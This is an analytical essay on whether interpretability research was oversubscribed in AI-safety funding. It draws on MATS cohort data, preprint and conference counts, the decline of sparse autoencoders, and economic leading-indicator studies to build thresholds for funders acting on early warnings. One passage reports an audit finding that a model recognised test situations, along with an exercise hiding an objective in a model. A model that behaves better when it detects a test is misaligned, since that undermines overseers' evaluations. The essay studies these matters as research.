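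A funder who checked the annual figures in May 2024 would have had complete data only through 2023. The number of interpretability preprints had risen by 54 percent, but their share of safety preprints had fallen or stayed level, depending on whether the funder included RLHF. Neither share would have supported MATS's view that interpretability was over-represented. But MATS was describing its own cohort, where interpretability was about three times as common as among safety preprints in 2023.

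A monthly count of preprints might have shown the growth sooner. Interpretability averaged about 10 preprints a month in 2023 and 21 in 2024. If the rate had doubled suddenly in January 2024, two months of data would have been enough to detect the change by the previous section's standard, and a warning could have come in March. A gradual rise would have taken until the summer or later to detect. At about the time MATS spoke up, a well-kept monthly count might therefore have shown that interpretability was growing, but not that it was growing faster than other directions.

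*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found that at the three main machine learning conferences, by contrast, the largest area of safety research from 2020 to 2022 was adversarial robustness, which tries to protect models against deliberately misleading inputs. Interpretability overtook it in 2023. The conferences accepted 657 interpretability papers from 2019 to 2026, the same as the number of preprints for 2025 alone.

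Most of these papers must be recent, because the conferences accepted only 215 safety papers of any kind from 2019 to 2023. The table shows the largest number that could have been on interpretability.

| Years | Safety papers | Most that could be on interpretability | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 9 | No breakdown |
| 2020–2022 | 105 | 52 | Adversarial robustness was larger |
| 2023 | 101 | 101 | Interpretability had overtaken robustness |
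| 2024–2026 | 2,113 | 657 | The total for all years |

At most 162 of the 657 papers can date from 2023 or earlier, so at least 495, or three quarters, appeared in 2024 or later. In those three years, interpretability made up between 23 and 31 percent of accepted safety papers. Most of the conference papers therefore appeared around or after MATS's decision.

Interpretability had taken the lead in paper counts earlier, in 2023. NeurIPS, the last of the three conferences each year, announced its decisions that September, so anyone who counted the papers immediately could have noticed the change eight months before MATS's statement. But it would have been poor grounds for a warning, because it showed only that interpretability had become larger than one other area, in a year with 101 safety papers.

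### The retreat from sparse autoencoders

By 2025 several researchers had lost confidence in sparse autoencoders. Garriga-Alonso lists the main complaints. The reconstructions accounted for only about 80 percent of the variance in a model's activations. Lee Sharkey's group came to doubt the theory of concepts behind the method, so it switched to decomposing models' weights. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that the usual procedure, in which an AI system writes a description of each concept, seemed to work as well on models with random weights as on trained ones. A random model has learned no concepts, so this suggested that plausible descriptions were not good evidence that an autoencoder had found any.

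Garriga-Alonso places the turning point at a March 2025 announcement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads. The team reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse at detecting harmful requests than linear probes, a much simpler tool that learns a single direction in the activations from labelled examples. It said it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. In December 2025 the team described a broader move to "pragmatic" interpretability. It would choose problems that matter directly for safety and judge methods by whether they help with concrete tasks, instead of trying to reverse-engineer models as completely as possible.

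The preprint count could not have shown this retreat, because its search terms include both "sparse autoencoders" and "probing". A researcher who switched from one to the other would still be counted. Interpretability preprints more than doubled in the year of the team's announcement. Some of those papers were probably under way before March, and others may have criticized the method, which would not have excluded them from the count.

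Citations would have helped even less. Anthropic's first paper on sparse autoencoders for language models came out in October 2023, so its two-year citation count wasn't complete until October 2025, seven months after Google DeepMind's announcement. That count would have included all the follow-up work from when enthusiasm was highest.

### How early the warning came

The table gives the time between MATS's statement of May 2024 and each later sign.

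| Later sign | Date | Months after May 2024 | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprints double in a calendar year | December 2024 | 7 | Rapid growth |
| Google DeepMind reports poor results | March 2025 | 10 | A popular method had disappointed |
| Two years of citations to Anthropic's first paper | October 2025 | 17 | Interest in the method during the boom |
| Share of safety preprints rises | December 2025 | 19 | Interpretability growing faster than its neighbours |
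| Google DeepMind's "pragmatic" approach | December 2025 | 19 | Doubts about the direction's original aims |

These dates assume that somebody was counting all along, but both the preprint series and the conference series in this section came out in 2026, about two years after MATS's statement. MATS reported its own data much faster. By January 2024, its staff knew how many trainees had joined each stream, and they published their conclusion about four months later.

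MATS's warning came about 31 months after Open Philanthropy's call. The previous section gave six months as the best case for applications to mentors, but that assumed the funding push itself would send people to mentorship programs within one round. There is little sign that this happened here. The named recipients in interpretability were mostly professors at established universities, and the enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders began more than a year after their awards. The 31-month gap therefore reflects when interest in interpretability grew more than how long a grant call takes to show up in mentorship data.

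MATS also had no formal indicator with a threshold that interpretability crossed. Its managers looked at the cohort, considered which research was most needed and decided that the balance was wrong. Another team with the same figures might have decided that 44 percent was fine. The lead times show that people close to applicants and mentors had the relevant information early, but not that a rule based on application counts would have produced the same warning.

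### Other explanations for the growth

ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and brought many new people into AI safety. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of interpretability preprints grew 8.1-fold, while the number of safety preprints as a whole grew 8.9-fold. If interpretability had kept pace with the field, it would have had about 723 preprints in 2025 instead of 657. The field's growth is therefore more than enough to account for the increase, although this comparison again includes RLHF.

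The grants from Open Philanthropy's call could explain only a small part of the growth in preprints between 2022 and 2025. If each of the six interpretability recipients produced four preprints in 2025 that would not otherwise have existed, those would account for 24 of the 576 additional preprints compared with 2022, or about 4 percent. In 2023, when there were only 44 more preprints than the year before, the same 24 would have been more than half of the increase, so the call may have mattered while the research direction was small.

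MATS's decision can't have had much effect on the totals either. MATS led only 48 of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences, though that was more than any other organisation. Moving a few of its places from interpretability to control would not have visibly changed the number of interpretability papers. The continued growth after May 2024 therefore doesn't mean that MATS's warning was wrong or that its response failed.

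### The case that interpretability was overweighted

The Long-Term Future Fund also became stricter with mechanistic interpretability. But it worked closely with MATS, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view separately. One of the fund's grantmakers ran a workshop for MATS's winter trainees, and the fund later supported 30 of the 42 who applied to it for money to continue their projects.

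The history of sparse autoencoders is also consistent with crowding. Garriga-Alonso describes a series of technical improvements in 2023 and 2024, several of which were different ways to train the same kind of network. Google DeepMind published its comparison with linear probes about 17 months after Anthropic's first paper. If many teams were refining the method while few were checking whether it beat simpler tools, the last person to join the refinement probably added little and could have added a lot by working on the comparison instead. The method would then have been oversubscribed within interpretability, and some of those researchers could have corrected this by changing projects without leaving interpretability.

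Disappointment with sparse autoencoders is not enough to show that interpretability as a whole had too many people, since a method can fail however many people work on it. Nobody could have known the outcome in 2023 without trying the method. The Google DeepMind team also stayed in interpretability, moving from sparse autoencoders to probes, which suggests that its members still thought the field contained better problems.

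A stronger argument for overweighting would compare interpretability with what its researchers could have done instead. In early 2024, AI control was a new research direction with few people in it. MATS planned to raise oversight and control from 17 to 27 percent, which implies that it expected a new trainee to add more there than in interpretability. Interpretability was oversubscribed in that sense, but MATS's expectation concerned only its own trainees and the mentors available to them. MATS also wanted a diverse portfolio in case some research agendas failed, so it had a reason to reduce interpretability's large share even if it thought the work was as valuable as any other.

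### The case that interpretability deserved its popularity

Supporters can point out that interpretability kept producing results after MATS reduced its share. In March 2025 Anthropic published an exercise in which one group trained a model to have a hidden objective and others tried to find it. In May 2026 the company introduced a method that turns a model's activations into readable text. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, when Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found that the model identified the situation as a test in 16 to 26 percent of benchmark transcripts, but in less than 1 percent of real-world ones. This matters to safety teams because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

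Garriga-Alonso thinks the reaction against sparse autoencoders was an "overcorrection". Many of the concepts they find make no sense, but a good portion do. Their inaccuracy is also less of an obstacle than it might seem, because researchers tracing how a model reaches an answer can add a component that contains everything the autoencoder missed. If this component matters, they know the explanation is incomplete. Garriga-Alonso hopes better training methods will help, and regards sparse autoencoders as the best attempt so far to break a language model's thinking into concepts.

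Garriga-Alonso, who makes this defence, is an interpretability researcher and mentored in the MATS cohort of winter 2023–24, so he has a stake in the field. But he admits that sparse autoencoders did not help his own research, which was on small networks he could analyse by hand. His argument is mainly about what the method might achieve in future. It gives a reason for some people to keep working on the method, but not as many as in 2024.

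Interpretability is still popular. In MATS's summer 2026 program it had slightly more applicants per stream than evaluations or control, though partly because it had fewer streams. Neither this demand nor the results since 2024 show whether interpretability had too many people in 2024, because the best teams could have produced good results even if the last people to join added little.

MATS could investigate that question by using its own records to find the admitted trainees whom mentors had ranked lowest in interpretability and in control, then asking reviewers to rate their later work. If the control trainees consistently did more valuable work, MATS would have evidence that it had admitted too many people to interpretability. A single cohort would be too small, since the winter 2023–24 program had only about 11 trainees in oversight and control, but MATS has now run enough programs to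 combine several.

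## False alarms, and the case for acting on early indicators

MATS reduced interpretability's share of its program before any count of papers could have justified the decision. Whether other funders should act that early depends on how often an early warning would be wrong and how much harm they would do by acting on it. The argument for acting early has four premises:

1. Early indicators, such as applications, move before a research direction becomes oversubscribed.
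2. They separate oversubscription from healthy growth well enough to be useful.
3. Acting early costs less than waiting for better evidence.
4. Funders can redirect people to other directions without losing them.

If all four are true, funders should act on early indicators. Each is open to a serious objection.

### Are early indicators early enough?

Applications usually rise before the number of researchers does, but the warning comes late if the direction is already crowded. Application numbers also don't reflect crowding caused by company hiring or a shortage of good problems.

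A late warning can still be useful, since a funder who counts applications when a call closes has not yet spent the money. In practice, the indicator only needs to move before the funder's next decision, and application counts nearly always do. However, the absence of a rise in applications doesn't show that a research direction has room for more work.

### Telling crowding from healthy growth

A promising new technique and a passing fashion can both double the number of applications to work on a research direction. If few directions are oversubscribed, most of an indicator's alarms can be false even if it classifies most directions correctly.

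Suppose 20 of 100 research directions are oversubscribed. An indicator flags 80 percent of those and 30 percent of the rest, so it gives 16 true alarms and 24 false ones. Only 40 percent of its alarms are true. The indicator is still informative because an alarm doubles the probability of oversubscription from 20 to 40 percent, and the absence of one lowers it to about 7 percent. An alarm may therefore justify a closer look at a direction, but it is weak evidence for cutting that direction's funding.

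Requiring a second alarm helps if the two indicators make different mistakes. Let r be the share of directions that each indicator flags, which is 0.8 among oversubscribed directions and 0.3 among healthy ones, and let ρ be the correlation between the two indicators within each group. Both flag a direction with probability

r² + ρ r(1 − r)

This is a version of the formula that *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a sheep disease, used to combine two tests with related errors.

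| Evidence | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 16 | 24 | 40% |
| Two, independent (ρ = 0) | 12.8 | 7.2 | 64% |
| Two, partly independent (ρ = 0.5) | 14.4 | 15.6 | 48% |
| Two that always agree (ρ = 1) | 16 | 24 | 40% |

Requiring two independent indicators to agree removes most of the false alarms but misses about three more oversubscribed directions. If the indicators have a correlation of 0.5, most of that improvement disappears. Medical tests have the same problem. In simulations, *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* found that a second test generally added less once the model allowed for dependence between the tests.

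Applications to a program and demand for its mentorship streams are far from independent. At MATS, everyone who applied to a stream in summer 2026 had first completed the general application. MATS had also shortened that application so that most people could finish it in one to two hours (MATS, 2026). If the shorter form attracted more people, some of them probably also applied to streams, which would have raised both counts for a reason unrelated to crowding. Applications to a separate funder are somewhat more independent, but the same person can apply to both the program and the funder, and AI writing tools or a widely reported model release can raise both totals.

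Counting only strong applicants might reduce false alarms, but applications are a poor guide to who will do well. MATS found that information from applications explained only 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three successive cohorts. A better second indicator would have a different source of error. One candidate is reviewers' comparisons of borderline proposals from different research directions, which a rise in applications would affect only if it changed which proposals were borderline.

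### The record in economics

The 80 and 30 percent in this example are invented. Economists have enough data to estimate such rates, and they have learned that an indicator can look much better in hindsight than it did at the time, because statistical agencies revise their figures and the people who maintain an index sometimes replace the series in it. A fair test therefore uses only the data available on the date of the forecast.

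In 1991, Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch tested whether the main US index of leading indicators, a composite of about ten series, helped to predict industrial production. The final, revised version of the index did, but the versions originally published did not. Diebold and Rudebusch suspected that changes in the index's composition explained the difference, since its compilers could choose series that fitted past recessions.

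McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003), in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index*, were more favourable. They forecast growth in a broader measure that combines employment, income and sales with industrial production. Even using the leading index as published at the time improved on forecasts based only on the broader measure's past values. They found little sign that the index's compilers had changed its components to fit history. But they worked for The Conference Board, which publishes the index, and they acknowledged that its 1996 revision had removed two false signals from the historical record. A later study, *Real‐time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators* (2011), found that the index helped predict growth in industrial production one to six months ahead between 1989 and 2009. Diebold and Rudebusch's result therefore seems too pessimistic in general, though their warning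 about hindsight still applies.

A well-designed index can also fail at the moment it is needed. *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators* (Stock and Watson, 1993) describes an index that estimated the probability of a recession six months ahead. Stock and Watson chose its seven leading indicators from a list of 55 and fitted the model to data up to September 1988. The index did very well on that data. It gave a probability of at least 75 percent in 32 months, and 25 of those forecasts were right. It gave less than 25 percent in 251 months, and a recession month followed in only four of those cases.

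The economy peaked in July 1990. Using data through June, Stock and Watson's model put the probability of recession at only 5 percent for each month from August to the following February. In August it forecast growth at an annual rate of 3.6 percent over the next six months, but activity fell at a 7.3 percent rate. The model relied heavily on interest rates. These had given strong signals before earlier recessions because monetary policy was tight, but policy was much looser in 1990.

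Stock and Watson then examined 45 indicators and found that almost all had done badly. The few that gave warning included building permits, consumer expectations and help-wanted advertising. These would have been hard to pick in advance because they had given unclear signals before the recessions of the 1970s and 1980s, as Stock and Watson (1992) noted in an earlier version of the paper. They did not become a dependable set afterwards either. In *How Did Leading Indicator Forecasts Do During the 2001 Recession?*, Stock and Watson (2003) found that a few indicators predicted slower growth in 2001 but none predicted how sharp the slowdown would be.

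False alarms can also last a long time. In December 2022, The Conference Board's *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession* (2022) projected a recession beginning around the end of that year or early in 2023. In February 2024, The Conference Board (2024) announced that its index of leading indicators no longer signalled a recession and that it had stopped forecasting one for that year. A funder who closed a program in response to a similar warning might have kept it closed for 14 months.

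### What alignment funders can learn from economists

Alignment has had only a few large funding pushes, and nobody has dated any case of oversubscription. Funders therefore can't tell which alarms were false, so they can't estimate how often an indicator gives false alarms. They can't get a rate from the interpretability case either, and anyone who searched its history for the measure that moved first would be repeating the compilers' supposed mistake with even less data.

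A funder can guard against hindsight by choosing its indicators and warning levels now, and by saving each figure as it first appeared. Saving the original figures is especially important for preprint counts, because improving the search also changes the counts for past years. Someone who tests a 2027 search on 2024 data may credit it with a warning that no one could have had in 2024.

McGuckin and Ozyildirim's result also suggests starting with an easier prediction. Funders can't yet test whether applications predict oversubscription, but they can test whether applications in a research direction predict how many people work in it a year later. Applications that don't predict this are of little use as a warning of crowding. Even if they do, they only forecast entry, and funders still need to judge separately whether the newcomers will be useful.

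### What happens once people know about the indicator

An indicator may become less accurate once a funder uses it, because applicants then have a reason to influence it. Suppose a funder announces that it will support fewer projects in any direction that attracts more than 30 percent of applications. Someone who studies a model's internal activations to detect deception could describe the work as interpretability or as monitoring, and would choose monitoring if interpretability were over the limit. The interpretability count would then fall even though no one had changed projects.

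Mentors' incentives depend on how the funder interprets demand. If the funder treats a long queue as a reason to pay for more places, mentors benefit from encouraging even applicants with no chance of getting in. If the funder treats the queue as a sign of crowding, mentors benefit from discouraging even good applicants. Nobody appears to have measured either effect in alignment, but applicants to mentorship programs can already see figures that give them reason to apply widely.

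Rules meant to make applications more manageable can distort the indicator too. MATS's *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* considers a limit of ten streams per person but finds no strong case for one. In summer 2026, 302 people applied to more than ten streams, 82 of them to more than 20. A limit of ten would have cut stream applications by about a quarter without any change in people's interests. Applicants might also have dropped the most competitive streams first, which would have made popular directions look less crowded.

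A funder can limit the damage from such changes by having reviewers classify projects by their questions and methods rather than by applicants' labels. It can also ask for preferences in a survey that doesn't affect selection. People then have less reason to misreport them, though they may put less thought into their answers.

Another difficulty is that successful warnings look like false alarms, because they prevent the oversubscription that would have proved them right. Suppose an indicator flags ten directions, four of which would have become oversubscribed. The funder steers newcomers away from all ten and prevents the problem in three of the four. The record now shows one true alarm and nine false ones, so an indicator that was right 40 percent of the time appears to be right 10 percent of the time, and the funder might abandon it even though it worked.

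The cleanest solution would be to leave some randomly chosen flagged directions alone and see what happens, but with so few directions, a clear answer would take many years. A more practical check is to follow the people the funder steered elsewhere and ask reviewers to compare their work with that of the last people admitted to the flagged direction.

### What a false alarm costs

In the invented example, a funder who acted on every alarm would restrict 24 healthy directions to relieve 16 crowded ones. A healthy direction might lose the people who would have made its most important discoveries, and nobody would know what those discoveries would have been. The funder might also lose researchers' trust, as a British research council did when it tried to steer whole fields.

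In 2011 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) began to decide which research areas should grow, stay level or shrink, based on each area's quality, importance to the country and existing capacity. Synthetic organic chemistry was among the first areas it chose to shrink. Times Higher Education reported that scientists, including the Nobel laureate Harry Kroto, blamed the "flawed evaluation and/or prejudice" of a few staff and called for a complete rethink of how the council made decisions. According to Chemistry World, the criticism forced EPSRC to consult researchers again.

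The scientists who objected had a stake in the funding, so their anger doesn't prove that EPSRC was wrong. But when researchers don't accept a warning, the funder loses time and goodwill even if the warning is right. Alignment funders depend on the same researchers as applicants, reviewers and mentors, so they would find such a dispute hard to ignore.

Defenders of early action can reply that waiting also does harm, and that the harm grows quickly as more people commit to a crowded direction. They can also point out that a funder doesn't have to respond drastically. David Delpy, then EPSRC's chief executive, promised that the reductions in synthetic organic chemistry would be gradual and regularly reviewed, and he expected part of them to come from existing grants running out. *Majority unscarred by EPSRC's final cuts* (Jump, 2012) reported that EPSRC ended up reducing only 14 of its 113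 areas. Acting early can therefore do less harm than waiting, depending on what the funder does.

### Can funders redirect people without losing them?

Some applicants seem flexible about which stream they join. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* shows that 24 of the 108 people who accepted places in summer 2026, or 22 percent, joined a stream they had ranked fourth or lower. But these figures exclude people who did not accept their offers, some of whom may have wanted a different stream.

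People also differ in what they are good at. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* estimated which skills made mentors more likely to rank an applicant. The coefficient for mathematics was 1.16 in interpretability and 0.15 in control and oversight, while the coefficient for software engineering was 0.09 in interpretability and 0.49 in control and oversight. These estimates are rough because each is based on about 325 applicants, few of whom mentors ranked. Still, they suggest that a mathematician whom a funder moves from interpretability to control may be less useful there than the average newcomer.

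Evidence from doctoral students suggests that changing fields early is a moderate setback. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) studied 171,347 doctoral applications to a large American university. An average change of discipline was associated with a 5.3 percent lower chance of admission, from a baseline of 15 percent. Students who enrolled after changing discipline graduated at a rate 10.7 percent lower at any given time, but they published about as much as other students and were cited about as often. A move between alignment directions is usually smaller than a move from physics to sociology, so the setback should be smaller too. The study also found weak evidence that a recommendation from someone in the new field removed much of the admissions penalty, so a mentor's support might make redirection easier.

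Rejection can drive people away. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, compared 623 junior scientists who had just missed an NIH grant with 561 who had just won one. They estimated that a near miss led to a 12.6 percent chance of disappearing permanently from NIH's records over the next ten years, though some of these people may have continued their research with other money. Among those who stayed, 16.1 percent of the near-miss group's papers in the next five years were in the top 5 percent of their field by citations, compared with 13.3 percent of the winners' papers.

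A funder would lose fewer people by offering applicants a place in another research direction than by rejecting them. It could try this with applicants whom mentors ranked but had no room for, because they have already shown that they are strong enough. This works only if other directions have funded places and willing mentors.

### Choosing a response

The easiest response to reverse is to publish demand by topic, so that applicants can see where competition is strongest. The funder can stop at any time and won't have turned anyone away. However, some readers may take high demand as a recommendation of the topic.

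Adding mentors in less crowded directions costs more but is also fairly easy to undo. MATS runs three programs a year, so it can reconsider its choice of mentors every few months. Even if the alarm was false, the extra mentors will have trained people. Adding mentors where the queue is longest, however, could worsen the crowding.

A cap on one direction's share of places turns some people away. The funder can lift it for the next round, but by then some of those people may have taken other jobs. Closing a call is the hardest measure to reverse. In 2011, according to the mathematics website The Aperiodical, EPSRC stopped accepting fellowship applications in all of mathematics except statistics and applied probability "until further notice". A researcher whose contract is ending can't plan around a closure with no end date, and reopening the call later won't necessarily bring that person back.

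These differences lead to a simple threshold rule. Let p be the probability that a direction is oversubscribed, given all the evidence. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, meaning the harm a response does if the direction is healthy. Let M be the cost of a missed warning, meaning the loss the response would have prevented if the direction is oversubscribed. On average, responding saves pM and costs (1 − p)F, so it is worthwhile when

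p > F / (F + M)

The table applies this to invented losses, in person-years of useful work. The last two columns give pM − (1 − p)F after one alarm (p = 40 percent) and after two independent alarms (p = 64 percent).

| Response | F | M | Threshold | Net gain, one alarm | Net gain, two alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish demand by topic | 1 | 10 | 9% | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Add mentors elsewhere | 5 | 20 | 20% | 5.0 | 11.0 |
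| Cap the direction's share | 25 | 30 | 45% | −3.0 | 10.2 |
| Close the call | 60 | 40 | 60% | −20.0 | 4.0 |

After one alarm, the funder should publish the figures or add mentors but leave the call open. After two independent alarms, every response is better than doing nothing, and adding mentors still has the largest net gain. With these costs, a cap is better than adding mentors only when p exceeds 67 percent, and closing the call, the strongest response, is better than a cap only when p exceeds 78 percent.

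The harm from false alarms and missed warnings is hard to estimate, but a funder can at least discuss it before an alarm arrives. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, studied warnings of financial crises and found that thresholds fitted to past data tend to be unstable and to work less well on new data. They recommend deriving the threshold from policymakers' preferences instead. Alignment funders have almost no past data, so they have little choice but to do the same.

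The probability p also depends on how common oversubscription is, and nobody knows that either. If 10 percent of directions are oversubscribed instead of 20, one alarm raises the probability to only 23 percent, and if 30 percent are, to 53 percent. Researchers on financial crises disagree about whether to include such base rates when a policymaker weighs missed crises against false alarms. Alessi and Detken (2014), in *On policymakers’ loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, prefer to leave them out, because the results then depend less on small changes in the policymaker's preferences. In the example, publishing demand and adding mentors are worthwhile at either base rate, but a cap is worthwhile only at the higher one. A funder who is unsure of the base rate therefore has another reason to prefer the milder responses.

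### When to wait

A new direction often attracts many people before anyone knows how much there is to find. Its early researchers may not produce much until enough of them are working on it, and their results are the best evidence of whether others should follow. A funder that restricts the direction too soon also loses that evidence.

Waiting can therefore be right even when p is above the threshold. Suppose p is 64 percent and closing the call now has an expected gain of 4. Suppose also that another year of research would show whether the direction is oversubscribed, but that closing the call a year late would prevent only half as much loss, 20 instead of 40. A funder that waited would close the call only if the direction was oversubscribed, for an expected gain of 0.64 × 20 = 12.8, more than three times the expected gain from closing it now.

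The same calculation favours adding mentors elsewhere immediately, because a mistake would do little harm. Adding them now is worth 11, compared with 0.64 × 10 = 6.4 after a year's wait. The funder could add the mentors now and postpone the decision about closing the call.

This argument holds only if the funder learns something during the year. If it doesn't, closing the call at the end of the year would do more harm than good on average, and the funder would have given up an expected gain of 4 for nothing. So before waiting, the funder should decide what evidence would change its mind, who will collect it and when it will reconsider. For a new interpretability method, it might pay a separate team to compare the method with simpler tools within a year.
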